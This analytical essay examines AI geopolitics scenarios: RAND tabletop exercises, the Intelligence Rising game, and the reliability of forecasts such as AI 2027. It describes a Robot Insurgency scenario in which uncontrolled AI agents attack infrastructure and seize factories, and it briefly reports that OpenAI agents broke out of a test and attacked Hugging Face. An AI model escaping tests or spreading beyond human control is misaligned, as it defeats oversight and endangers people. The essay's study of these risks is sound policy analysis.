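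The teams presented their cases to Eisenhower in July. The policy he approved in October combined parts of the first two cases by keeping containment but relying much more on nuclear weapons. Solarium gave the president a strong argument for each option, from a team assigned to make it, but it could not show him how Moscow would respond.

Pierre Wack, a planner at the oil company Shell, wrote scenarios in the early 1970s for managers who expected oil to stay cheap. His team asked what the governments of oil-producing countries wanted, and saw that some had little reason to pump more oil than they needed to fund their spending, so one scenario included a sharp rise in prices. In October 1973 Arab producers cut their output, and within months the price had roughly quadrupled. The scenarios were relevant to how fast Shell should expand its refineries. Wack later argued that scenarios are useless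 unless they change how managers see the world.

Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, trace Shell's approach to Kahn's and credit it with helping the company do much better than its competitors. The case made scenario planning popular in business. But it is a single success, and companies whose scenarios misled them had less reason to write about it.

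### The day after AGI

RAND's best-known exercises on AI use a method called "The Day After", in which a small group advises on a crisis that has already begun. RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* describes how researchers took the method from studies of nuclear proliferation and applied it to attacks on information systems. RAND adapted the method again for its initiative on the geopolitics of AGI, which began in December 2023, according to RAND's *On the Geopolitics of AGI*. By October 2025 the team had run 52 sessions using nine crises, totaling more than 1,400 player hours, according to Rich Girven, who works on the series. RAND's undated page *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* now puts the number of sessions in the hundreds.

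A session lasts two hours and needs no preparation. Between 10 and 16 people usually play the most senior members of the US National Security Council, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser. An expert briefs them on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future. They discuss what it means and what the president should do, then receive a second briefing, in which the crisis has usually worsened. At the end they look back at their first advice. Notetakers record what the participants argued about, what abilities they wished the government had, and what plans they thought someone should have written beforehand.

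*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six sessions of a crisis scenario called Two Moonshots. In the first briefing, American intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on building AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company says its system has passed a threshold the company considers AGI and asks the government for direct support.

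Participants first had to decide whether to believe China's 12-month schedule and the American company's announcement. Both depended on technical claims that the officials could not check, so they wanted the government to have its own means of understanding frontier AI at home and abroad. They often recommended investing capital and relaxing energy regulations to speed up American developers, and they discussed giving laboratories access to sensitive or even classified data. They also wanted a framework for cooperation between the government and AI companies to be ready before a company asked for help.

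Participants disagreed about the first-mover advantage, a lasting benefit from being first to build AGI. Those who believed in it wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required the government to bypass its usual procedures. They were also more willing to consider measures that might help American AI but make relations with China less stable. Participants who worried more about threats to humanity than about falling behind would have given up some of the American advantage for an understanding with China. Such opposite advice about the same crisis is much what one would expect from the model by Roussel and colleagues.

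But the sessions don't prove that the belief caused the advice, because people who already favoured confrontation may have found a first-mover advantage plausible for that reason. RAND could test whether the belief affects the advice by telling some groups that AGI brings a permanent lead and others that rivals will catch up within months, then comparing their recommendations.

The participants wanted the government to be able to judge quickly whether the advantage would last. This is a sensible request but very hard to meet, because in Sytsma's simulations the answer depends mainly on whether AI improves itself faster than knowledge leaks to rivals. Officials could hardly know this on the day a company announced AGI.

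### When nobody knows who attacked

A companion report by Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), also called *Infinite Potential*, covers a crisis in which AI itself is the danger. A huge cyberattack hits vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, and kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks. Participants don't know who is responsible until a week later in the story, when they learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack, are spreading through computer systems around the world and have begun to take over factories.

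RAND ran this exercise, Robot Insurgency, four times in the spring and summer of 2025, with 50 participants in all. Seventeen were current or former US government officials, seven of them at the most senior level, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. All 11 participants in the fourth session were current or former officials, but the third had only one, along with 11 analysts, nine of them junior.

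In every session, the advice depended on who the participants thought had attacked. If they blamed China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to head off Chinese moves elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If they blamed terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If they blamed a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China at once to lock down networks before the agents spread further. The government could not prepare to fight China around Taiwan while seeking its close cooperation.

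Most published scenarios treat loss of control and great-power war as separate endings. Robot Insurgency suggests how loss of control could lead to war. A government that mistakes a runaway AI for a Chinese attack might start a war with China, the country whose help it needs most, and fear of further attacks would make the mistake more likely. Participants said uncertainty about what might come next would push them towards more aggressive action.

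They also looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attackers might have penetrated, and planning how to disable dangerous robots. These recommendations are the easiest to accept because people can agree on them without first settling an argument about China or AGI.

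The discussion also exposed practical gaps. In all four sessions, participants doubted whether the United States could shut down its robots, drones and automated control systems on a large scale, and they asked which ones it could switch off separately. Many thought that existing capabilities could not deal with such an attack at all. These gaps are some of the best evidence an exercise can produce, because the government can investigate them even if a runaway AI never attacks Los Angeles. For example, if experienced officials do not know whether anyone has a list of vulnerable systems, the government can find out now.

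Later exercises covered other crises and other governments. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in another report called *Infinite Potential*, describe ten sessions with 119 participants. In the scenario, an AI-designed virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic while states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. This crisis is from RAND's Wild Frontier world, where dangerous abilities spread to many actors. The participants' highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning, which a government could improve without knowing who was winning the race.

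*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (2026), by Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, reports on sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each session, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members. Such exercises let middle powers rehearse their own decisions, even though they have little to do in most race scenarios.

### The rules of Intelligence Rising

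RAND's exercises begin with a scripted crisis, whereas the players of Intelligence Rising bring the crisis about themselves. Researchers in Oxford and Cambridge developed the game from an unstructured role-play they first tried in 2017. The game is meant to let people explore possible futures for AI and to make them aware of catastrophic risks.

Four teams usually play the governments of the United States and China, one American technology company, such as Alphabet or Microsoft, and one Chinese company, such as Tencent or Baidu. A turn represents two years and goes roughly as follows:

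1. The teams negotiate with one another.
2. Each team chooses two policy actions, which it describes in its own words, and divides its research effort among AI projects. It can keep either choice secret.
3. All the teams commit themselves before learning what the others have done.
4. The facilitator decides what happens, using dice and the teams' budgets and their strength in diplomacy, military force and hacking.

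In the game, AI advances along two lines of research, one in language and understanding the world, the other in learning to act in complex environments. Each new level brings useful products but also "concerns", such as disinformation, which reduce global stability unless someone deals with them. The last level is radically transformative AI, Gruetzemacher and colleagues' term for AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. It can be an AGI that pursues goals or a collection of AI services. Teams can win by their own criteria, but under some conditions everyone loses.

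Their paper draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, which took almost 200 hours altogether, or about four and a half hours each. Most games had 8 to 12 players, but those at conferences had 20 to 60. Players included students, academics and staff of AI companies, insurers and think tanks.

### What players do, and how the games end

Theft was one of the most common events. Governments, and sometimes companies, hacked their rivals for model weights and research secrets, and teams that had led for hours learned near the end that their work had been stolen. Players also deceived one another. A company might sign a treaty against advancing AI further and continue in secret. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025) highlights the designers' warning that companies stress safety to governments but often give it low priority internally.

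The teams tended to form two national blocs. Chinese companies worked closely with their government from the beginning, and the players sometimes acted as a single team although nobody had told them to. The American government had to bargain with its companies and usually ended up in partnership with them, but the companies often kept the final decision on whether to deploy the most advanced AI. American elections, held every second turn, distracted the government and could upset its existing agreements.

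In about a third of the most recent games, China used force to seize Taiwan's chip factories. This set American companies back considerably and made the world less stable. It slowed AI progress but did not stop it, which suggests that controlling the factories would not settle the race.

Near the end of a game, the team or bloc in second place often faced the choice discussed in the literature on preventive war, which is whether to attack a rival before it becomes too strong. In quite a few games it attacked the leader to stop it from deploying its AI, and in a few someone used nuclear weapons. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that war never improved a game's ending. It destroyed data centres and safety research and gave the survivors a reason to rush deployment.

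In other games, the parties negotiated at the last minute, but the talks usually failed. In the few games where they agreed to slow down or build AI jointly, the facilitator could ask each party in secret whether it would comply. Cheating was harder when the parties had put more effort into verification, but usually at least one team with substantial research capacity still cheated.

The games seldom ended with a single winner. Often several teams reached the final level on the last turn, which the designers describe as "winners take all rather than winner takes all". The facilitator then judged how safe each system was, and each team rolled dice to decide whether its system was safe. If any system was unsafe, the game ended badly for the world. With three teams and an 80% chance of safety for each, the chance that all three systems were safe would be 51% (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). More rarely, one side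 gained such an advantage in hacking that it won before anyone had built the final technology.

In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly gave the team about to deploy its AI the option to wait because of safety concerns. No team took it. Games went better when players paused before anyone reached the final level, or when states coordinated, though the designers consider such caution perhaps less realistic. The contrast still supports agreeing on limits well in advance, because a team that has spent the whole game trying to win finds it very hard to stop just before deployment.

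Gruetzemacher and colleagues do not report how many games ended in each way. Words such as "often" and "usually" reflect what three facilitators remembered, helped by forms they had filled in after 17 of the 43 games. A colleague who had not run any games led the discussion in which the facilitators compared their answers.

### How much of this is in the rules?

Many of these patterns come partly from the game's design. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they designed it so that companies race ahead and cause new problems unless governments act early. When players representing governments then struggle to keep up, the result reflects a belief the designers already held. The game adds new information only when players know they could act early and still do not, which the facilitators say happened in most games.

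The many multipolar endings have a similar explanation. Rivals caught up through theft, which the players chose, but the facilitator could also give everyone access to a breakthrough by announcing it as an independent discovery. The games are therefore weak evidence about whether a real leader could keep its lead, and much better evidence about how people act when several of them are close to winning.

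The rule that one unsafe system ruins the outcome for everyone also assumes that safe systems can't contain an unsafe one, and experts disagree about that. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think that good AIs might help people contain bad ones. A game designer who shared their view could let two safe systems protect everyone from a third, unsafe one, and the same choices by the same players would then lead to good outcomes far more often.

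The two sets of exercises give the people who run them different kinds of influence.

| | RAND's Day After AGI exercises | Intelligence Rising |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Two hours | About four and a half hours |
| Usual number of players | 10 to 16 | 8 to 12 |
| Who plays China | Nobody, since everyone advises the American president | One or two teams, with players mostly from Europe and North America |
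| What causes the crisis | A script written in advance | The players' choices, the facilitator and dice |
| What the organisers collect | Disagreements, missing abilities and missing plans | Patterns that the facilitators noticed |

RAND's second briefing is scripted, so the crisis gets worse even if participants give good advice in the first turn. The exercise can show what officials would recommend, but not whether their advice would work. In Intelligence Rising, decisions have consequences, but these depend on a facilitator's opinion about how China, Congress or an AI system would react.

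Organisers with a stake in the result can misuse this power. In Millennium Challenge 2002, a large American military exercise, retired Marine general Paul Van Riper played the enemy. He sent orders by motorcycle messenger to avoid electronic surveillance and sank 16 American ships in the simulation, including an aircraft carrier. The organisers then refloated the fleet and restricted what he could do, and the American side won, though the navy probably learned more from his first attack than from the official result.

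Players in AI games can spring fewer surprises of this kind, because nobody knows what the most advanced systems could do. If a player says that superintelligence finds every enemy submarine, the facilitator has to accept or reject the claim without evidence. The technology in the game Intelligence Rising has held up quite well so far. Its designers deliberately made AI progress faster than they expected, to shake players' assumptions, and found that reality was closer to the game's pace than to their own forecasts. But this supports only the game's treatment of the years up to 2024, and its conclusions about war and safety concern later years.

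### Who is in the room

The players differ from the people who would decide in a real crisis. At least 39 of the 43 Intelligence Rising games had some participants who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. All five conference games took place at meetings of the effective altruism community, which pays unusual attention to the risks of AI. The designers think players' knowledge of the field makes the play more realistic, but it also means many players already know the same theories of races and runaway AI and can act them out.

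The games are particularly doubtful evidence of how China would behave. Players representing its government tended to take safety at least as seriously as the American team, and those representing companies were the least responsible. Over the years, this helped make the facilitators more willing to accept a Chinese victory, especially if an agreement protected the independence of Western states. But the players representing China were mostly Westerners. The facilitators say that players who are confident in a role may still portray it inaccurately, and that even Americans have trouble switching from playing a Democratic president to playing a Republican one.

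Games can also leave out roles. In early versions, the designers tried adding players who had neither advanced AI nor authority over companies that had it. These players had few moves and rarely changed the result, which fits the pessimistic view of middle powers. But a game about AI research gives such countries little to do, and one about trade, chip supplies or treaty inspections would give them more. The game also left out start-ups as full participants, although the designers note that small companies were building some of the best AI by 2024.

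Players especially resisted the idea that a single company could become rich enough to take control of the future. The designers could not tell whether this was good judgement or a lack of imagination, and they mention the East India Company, which ruled much of India in the eighteenth century, as a precedent for company rule. Published scenarios also give this possibility little space. If scenario writers and players share a blind spot, more games with similar people won't reveal it.

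RAND's selection of participants has a different bias. The team started with people whose current or last government office dealt with AI, added agencies that AGI might affect, and then accepted recommendations and officials who had shown an interest. This should bring in people likely to advise on AI, but it could leave out a powerful official who has no interest in the subject and would still help make decisions in a crisis. RAND responds by keeping the format short and easy to run, so that many different groups can take part.

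### A sample of games

Suppose 30 of the 43 Intelligence Rising games had ended in catastrophe. The catastrophe rate would be about 70%, give or take 14 percentage points. That would estimate how often this game ends in catastrophe with this kind of player, but not the chance of a real catastrophe, because all 43 games shared their main rules and the three facilitators regularly exchanged lessons. Another thousand games would shrink the margin of error but would not make the rules more accurate.

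The refusal to delay deployment calls for the same caution. It happened without exception in so many games that it is unlikely to be a coincidence, but players knew the game was about to end. Waiting meant losing, and nobody would have to live with an unsafe system. A real executive might be more careful with a family to protect, or less careful with a fortune at stake. Facilitators could test how much knowing the end time matters by keeping the last turn secret and seeing whether anyone waits.

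Neither group of designers claims to predict the future. Girven writes of RAND's series that "the goal is not prediction but preparedness", and a missing shutdown plan is worth fixing even if the crisis that revealed it is improbable. Smith and colleagues also hope to compare enough sessions to judge which policies are best. More sessions can show which policies officials prefer and how consistently, but not which ones succeed, because the crisis is scripted.

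Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge most of their study's weaknesses, including that its three facilitators helped design the game and write the paper. They would like teams in other parts of the world to build their own games and compare results, which is the best remedy available. If a game designed in Beijing with Chinese officials also ended with the loser attacking the leader, the pattern would be much more convincing than after another 40 games in Britain. The comparison would have to involve people with different assumptions. The AI Futures Project also drew on exercises in writing *AI 2027*, so a pattern that appears in both a game and a story may come from the same small group of people.

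CNAS recommends an exercise on stopping a Chinese AGI project, but neither design would be enough for it. A scripted exercise could show whether American officials agree on what would justify an attack, and how much their views depend on believing in a first-mover advantage. To learn anything about what would happen after an attack, the organisers would also need a Chinese team that knows Beijing's politics and is free to retaliate in ways the Americans have not planned for.

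## How likely is each outcome, and how far can the estimates be trusted?

In exercises, officials' advice depends on whether they expect a lasting first-mover advantage, but the exercises cannot establish how likely that advantage is. A government dividing money and attention among several possible outcomes needs at least a rough idea of how likely each one is. Planners have argued for decades about whether anyone can make such estimates.

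### Plausible or probable?

Pierre Wack, who wrote Shell's oil scenarios, wanted managers to understand what drove events rather than bet on one future. In a 1985 *Harvard Business Review* article, he argued that forecasts are dangerous because they are often right. Forecasters usually assume that tomorrow will resemble today, so they fail when the world changes sharply, which is when managers most need a warning. Assigning probabilities can also defeat the purpose of writing several scenarios, because a manager who hears that one has a 60% chance may plan for that one and forget the rest.

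The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who has spent decades scoring experts' predictions, disagrees. Tetlock and Scoblic's *Can We Reconcile Narrativist and Probabilistic Modes of Thinking?* (2021) describes two camps. Scenario planners think there are so many possible futures that people can judge them only as plausible or implausible, while forecasters think they can estimate the odds. Policymakers have often wanted odds. In 1973, according to Lawfare, Henry Kissinger described policymaking as "making complicated bets about the future" and wished someone would supply him with the odds.

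Words express likelihood less precisely than numbers. In 1951 American intelligence analysts warned of a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia. Sherman Kent, a senior analyst, later asked the colleagues who had agreed on this phrase what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. "Plausible" is just as vague. Someone who calls a Chinese seizure of Taiwan's chip factories plausible might mean a 2% chance or a 40% chance, which would require very different preparations.

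In Mechanical Dolphin's interview *The Only Winning Move* (2020), Scoblic criticises the belief, which he dates to the 1950s, that careful enough modelling can reveal the future. He also thinks some scenario planners make the opposite mistake and treat the future as so open that nobody can know anything about it.

The best argument against probabilities in this field is that there are no past cases to base them on. A forecaster can estimate whether a government will fall by starting from how often similar governments have fallen, but no country has ever built superintelligence. Convergence Analysis, a research group that favours scenario planning for AI, adds that forecasters have a weak record on easier AI questions. In a 2019 tournament on Metaculus, a website that pools many people's forecasts, the crowd only narrowly beat chance, according to one analysis. Another analysis, which covered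 different AI questions, rated the crowd's forecasts more favourably but also found that AI is harder to forecast than most subjects. AI researchers do no better as a group, and in a large survey their answers changed with the wording of the questions.

Planners who refuse to give a number still judge how likely each outcome is. If an agency spends ten times as much preparing for a Chinese victory as for runaway AI, it must believe that the first is more likely, worse, or easier to do something about, but outsiders can't tell which. If it wrote down even a rough probability, critics could see what they disagreed with.

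### Why detail misleads

If a scenario depends on ten independent steps that are each 80% likely, the chance that all of them happen is about 11%. Yet people often find a story more convincing when it has more steps.

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed this with professional forecasters at a conference in Istanbul in 1982. They asked one group how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another group how likely a Soviet invasion of Poland was, followed by the same break in relations. The second outcome is one way the first could happen, so it cannot be more likely. But the forecasters gave it an average probability of 0.47%, compared with 0.14% for a break in relations from any cause.

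The 11% figure also assumes that the steps are independent, which is seldom true in a story about AI. If AI research speeds up faster than expected, for example, theft, government takeovers and threats of war may all become more likely together. Suppose there is a 50% chance that every step is 95% likely and a 50% chance that every step is 65% likely. Each step is still 80% likely on average, but the chance of all ten rises to about 31% (0.5 × 0.95¹⁰ + 0.5 × 0.65¹⁰ ≈ 0.31).

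A story can also be wrong as a whole but get most of its steps right. With ten independent steps at 80% each, the chance that at least eight happen is about 68%. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, makes a similar point in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). He says vague claims are more likely to be true, but specific ones are worth working out even when any particular one is unlikely. However, a story that gets eight steps right may still miss the two that decide who ends up in control.

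An unlikely story can have a more likely ending, because other stories may end the same way. If five stories end with one dominant power, each has a 4% chance and no two can both happen, then the chance of one dominant power is at least 20%. Someone who had read only one of the five might put it at 4%.

### What working through scenarios does to people's judgement

Tetlock tested this danger in experiments described in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Participants estimated the chances of several possible futures for Canada (including the secession of Quebec) or, in another experiment, for Japan. They then worked through scenarios that divided these broad futures into more specific ones, and estimated the chances again. Only one of the futures could happen, so their probabilities should have added up to no more than 100%, but after the scenario exercise the estimates added up to considerably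 more.

The experts who usually forecast best were the most affected. Tetlock calls them foxes because they draw on many ideas, unlike hedgehogs, who explain most things with one big idea. Foxes found it easier to imagine how each future might come about, so they gave too many futures too much probability. Hedgehogs were better at dismissing stories that did not fit their theory. The exercise also did not make the forecasts more accurate.

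An official who reads several vivid scenarios about AI could make the same mistake. She might start by giving 30% to one dominant power, 40% to several powers and 30% to loss of control. After reading a good story about each, she raises them to 45%, 50% and 40%, which add up to 135%. Dividing each by 1.35 gives 33%, 37% and 30%, close to her first estimates. This removes the contradiction, but she still doesn't know whether those first estimates were any good.

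Other experiments found benefits. Paul Schoemaker, a researcher on business strategy, reported in 1993 that people who worked with several scenarios generally gave wider ranges for uncertain quantities, which is probably an improvement because people tend to give ranges that are too narrow. Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf found in 2013 that, compared with conventional strategic planning, scenario planning led to better decisions and made people less likely to change their choice when someone described the same facts differently.

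These results are compatible with Tetlock's, because scenarios can help people notice their overconfidence and still leave them with probabilities that make no sense. None of the experiments concerned anything as unfamiliar as superintelligence, and a classroom task is very different from a cabinet's decision. Even so, they suggest using scenarios first to find possibilities that everyone had missed, then making the probabilities add up before using them.

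### One estimate of how the race ends

Few writers have estimated how likely the main outcomes of the race are. The forum post *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* gives estimates, but all its inputs are one person's judgement, and it presents no data to support them.

The writer first estimates whether the project leading the race will try to bring about control by one nation or a world in which no nation can dominate the rest. The writer then estimates the chance that each attempt avoids an existential catastrophe, in which humanity dies out or loses its power to AI.

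| The leading project tries for | Chance that it tries this | Chance of avoiding catastrophe | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A unipolar outcome | 2/3 | 1/4 | 1/6, or 17% |
| A multipolar outcome | 1/3 | 3/4 | 1/4, or 25% |

The remaining 7/12, or 58%, is the chance of catastrophe. The writer thinks a bid for sole control is more dangerous because a rushed project would neglect safety and its owners might misuse what they built.

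Now suppose that a bid for sole control has a 1/2 chance of avoiding catastrophe instead of 1/4. The unipolar outcome rises to 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, the multipolar one stays at 1/4, and catastrophe falls to 5/12. One dominant power is now likelier than several, although the leading project's aims and the safety of cooperation are unchanged. The two outcomes are equally likely when this chance is 3/8, and nobody has evidence good enough to tell 3/8 from 1/4. Above 9/16, sole control is also likelier than catastrophe.

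The estimates depend as much on the calculation's structure as on the numbers put into it. The calculation assumes that a project that avoids catastrophe gets the outcome it wanted. But in one of the post's stories, a country secretly tries to gain a decisive advantage, and its rivals find out and force it to join a multinational project. If half of the bids for sole control that avoid catastrophe ended this way, the probability of a unipolar outcome would fall to about 8% and that of a multipolar outcome would rise to about 33%.

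The calculation also assigns no probability to a world without superintelligence, which the writer considers very unlikely. Someone who gave a lasting stall a 30% chance would have to multiply all three results by 0.7, which would lower the probability of catastrophe to about 41%. A commenter objected that the post seemed to assume that some country would gain a decisive advantage before AI threatened everyone. The writer replied that AI takeover was the most likely result, and that a country could gain such an advantage only if it had a large secret lead and had learned to control superintelligence.

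Daniel Kokotajlo is about as pessimistic. In a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he gave roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if the United States and China adopted the slowdown described in *AI 2040*. His group puts the chance that they adopt it, or something like it, at 5% to 20%. Together these figures imply a 4% to 17% chance of a negotiated slowdown that ends well. His estimate and the previous one do not cover quite the same outcomes, and both come from people who have long worried about AI takeover, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

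### Who is good at forecasting AI?

People with different backgrounds disagree far more. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, to estimate risks to humanity. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. Convergence Analysis notes that the two groups had not converged after months of debate, even though the organisers rewarded participants for persuading one another.

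Superforecasters have been less reliable than AI experts on the speed of recent AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, and only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic. For instance, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic together to reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. Todd also underestimated progress himself. In 2025 he expected AI to solve 32% of the problems in FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, by the end of 2026, but it had solved 94% by September.

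Some forecasts were too high. Respondents to a survey about 2025 expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, to reach 88% by the end of the year, but it reached only 81%. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* does not treat this overshoot as a reason for forecasters as a whole to change their views much. Todd notes that most forecasters, himself included, were right to expect no large effects on employment or economic output by now.

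Superforecasters often do well in politics by expecting things to stay much as they are, since most governments survive the year and most crises end without war. The same habit can mislead them about a technology that improves every few months. A race for dominance is hard to divide into a technical part for AI experts to forecast and a political part for superforecasters. Neither group has a record of forecasting what a nuclear power does when its rival is about to build superintelligence.

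### How AI 2027 has done so far

AI Futures Project has graded the predictions in its scenario *AI 2027* more than once. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) compared the scenario's first months with what happened, and found that measurable progress had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace and that most of the other predictions were on schedule. At 65% of the predicted pace, something that the scenario puts 21 months after its publication would happen after about 32 months (21 ÷ 0.65).

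The results behind that figure varied widely. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the forecast of $18 billion, while the best score on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 was 74.5%, well below the predicted 85%. The figure also depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 graded predictions concerned computing power, which had mostly grown on schedule, so the group averaged over categories to stop one subject from dominating. Counting each prediction equally would have given 75%.

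In August the AI Futures Project raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%. It had also removed some older predictions, including those for mid-2025 test scores, so part of the increase may come from that removal rather than from faster progress.

The forecasts changed again three months later. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated from these figures that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, a level reached five months earlier than in *AI 2027*. In August, even the version of their own model with the most aggressive assumptions had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They all now think that an AI able to replace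 a company's entire research staff will probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development.

Others read the evidence differently. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, a blog post about the same update, puts the chance of such an AI in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, looks at the length of the tasks that AI completes inside OpenAI. He finds that this length grew much more slowly from June to October than *AI 2027* projected, and that real work is messier than the tests. METR's estimate concerns the speed of research at Anthropic and Naam's concerns particular tasks at OpenAI, so both could be right. Whether the world is ahead of the scenario or behind it can therefore depend on the measure used.

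AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 within three months. Revising a forecast in response to new evidence is reasonable, but a planner should not rely on the exact date when the estimate can move by more than a year in a single quarter.

### What the grades leave out

Most of the graded predictions are about revenue, computing power and test scores. Fewer are about competition among countries and companies, and those have a mixed record.

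| Prediction in *AI 2027* | What the AI Futures Project found in 2026 |
|---|---|
| The leading Chinese company is about six months behind in mid-2026 | About seven months, on an index that combines many tests |
| China has about 12% of the world's computing power for AI | Still a reasonable guess, but the evidence is thin |
| China starts to nationalise its AI research in mid-2026 | Apparently not |
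| The leading American company is three to nine months ahead of its American rivals | Closer to zero to two months |
| By mid-2026 the leading company can keep out major criminal groups and disloyal employees | Probably not, since companies cannot yet secure themselves against their own AI agents |

The two predictions that have held up best describe how much each side has. The prediction that failed most clearly is about a political decision, and the rest of the story depends heavily on that decision. The scenario places the Chinese theft of an American model in February 2027, so nobody can grade that prediction yet. The group did not grade its prediction about the leading Chinese company's computing budget because it had too little information.

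American politics has also diverged from the scenario. In *AI 2027*, the leading company largely wins the government over, but Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the Trump administration had been more willing to restrain AI companies than he expected. He now thinks governance is going better than he expected and alignment somewhat worse. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked the company Hugging Face, a more serious incident than any in the scenario's account of 2026.

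A good grade for pace is little evidence of who will end up in control. A scenario with the same revenues, test scores and computing power as *AI 2027*, but in which the United States and China sign a treaty in 2028, would also have received 65% in February. *AI 2027*'s own two endings share every event until the committee votes in the autumn of 2027, so nothing that happens before then can show directly which is more likely. The grades are evidence against a scenario in which AI stalled in 2025. The group that wrote *AI 2027* also did the grading, although it publishes its figures so that others can check them.

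### Two earlier forecasts

Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, *What 2026 looks like* (2021), described each year from 2022 to 2026 and was published more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. He expected the real world to diverge quickly from his story, but Clara Collier, who interviewed him for *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026), found his predictions "frighteningly accurate".

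Scott Alexander's *Introducing AI 2027* (Astral Codex Ten) lists some predictions that Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario got wrong. Alexander helped write *AI 2027*, so he is not a neutral judge. The United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022, but Kokotajlo had expected this in mid-2024. AI beat people at the negotiation game Diplomacy about three years earlier than he predicted, and the rise in AI propaganda he expected did not happen.

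A reader who graded the scenario's predictions for 2022 to 2024 counted 19 of 35 as completely right, nine as partly right or ambiguous, and seven as wrong. The share that was completely right fell from seven of nine for 2022 to five of ten for 2023 and seven of 16 for 2024. The numbers are small, but a scenario is likely to become less accurate the further ahead it looks. *AI 2027* should lose accuracy faster once AI begins to speed up its own development, and its writers warned that their forecast was much better grounded through 2026 than afterward.

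The success of Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast is a reason to take him seriously, though people hear most about forecasts that came true. If 20 people had written such stories in 2021, the best would probably have looked impressive by 2026 even if all 20 had been guessing. Kokotajlo anticipated a different kind of complaint, and challenged critics to produce a story they had written that same year that was as detailed and more accurate. That is a fair test, and very few people had written anything that could pass it.

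*Situational Awareness* (2026), a forum post that grades Leopold Aschenbrenner's essays of the same name after two years, finds three major predictions on track, one clearly wrong, two undecided and two too early to grade. The wrong prediction was that open-source models would fade. This matters for his account of the race, since a country cannot easily keep a long lead while anyone can download models that are nearly as good.

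### Questions that time will answer

*A Better Crystal Ball* (Scoblic and Tetlock, *Foreign Affairs*, 2020) proposes combining scenarios with probability forecasts. Planners first write several scenarios. They then look for early events that would be more likely under one scenario than another, and turn each event into a question with a deadline and a definite answer. Forecasters estimate the probability of each event and revise their estimates as news comes in. Once the answers are known, planners give more weight to the scenarios that made those answers more likely.

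CSET, the research centre at Georgetown University, tried something similar with a forecasting project called Foretell. CSET's *Future Indices* explains that a question precise enough to score is usually too narrow to interest a policymaker. A broad question such as "Will one country dominate the world through AI?" can't be scored, at least not in time to use the answer. Foretell was meant to overcome this difficulty by asking groups of smaller questions, which together can show which way events are moving.

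RAND and Metaculus have since turned the idea into a procedure. In *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, Agachi, Jørgensen and Hickman start by agreeing on the problem and who needs the answer. They then write scenarios, break them down into drivers and observable signs, and turn the signs into questions. They rank the questions by importance, feed the forecasts back into the scenarios, and repeat the process as questions close. They prefer questions whose answers would help someone decide what to do (those with a high "value of information"). Asking whether next year's best model will beat this year's would help a planner little, because the answer is yes in almost every scenario.

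For the contest over AI, three questions might look like this. All three would close on 31 December 2027.

| Question | A yes would favour scenarios in which | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Will the best Chinese model have a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index that an American model first reached less than four months earlier? | Rivals catch up easily | The index covers only models that outsiders can test |
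| Will China's government publicly order at least two leading AI developers to merge or pool their computing power? | China races for the frontier | China could do this in secret |
| Will the United States and China publish a joint text that caps the size of training runs or lets each inspect the other's data centres? | The powers negotiate a limit | The two could sign a text and not carry it out |

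Suppose a planner gives a 10% chance to a world in which the two powers negotiate a working limit. She thinks there is a 40% chance that they will publish an agreed text by the end of 2027 if they are heading for that world, and a 2% chance if they are not. If the text appears, her estimate should rise to about 69% (0.04 ÷ (0.04 + 0.018)). If it does not, her estimate should fall only to about 6%, because she already expected that no text would appear.

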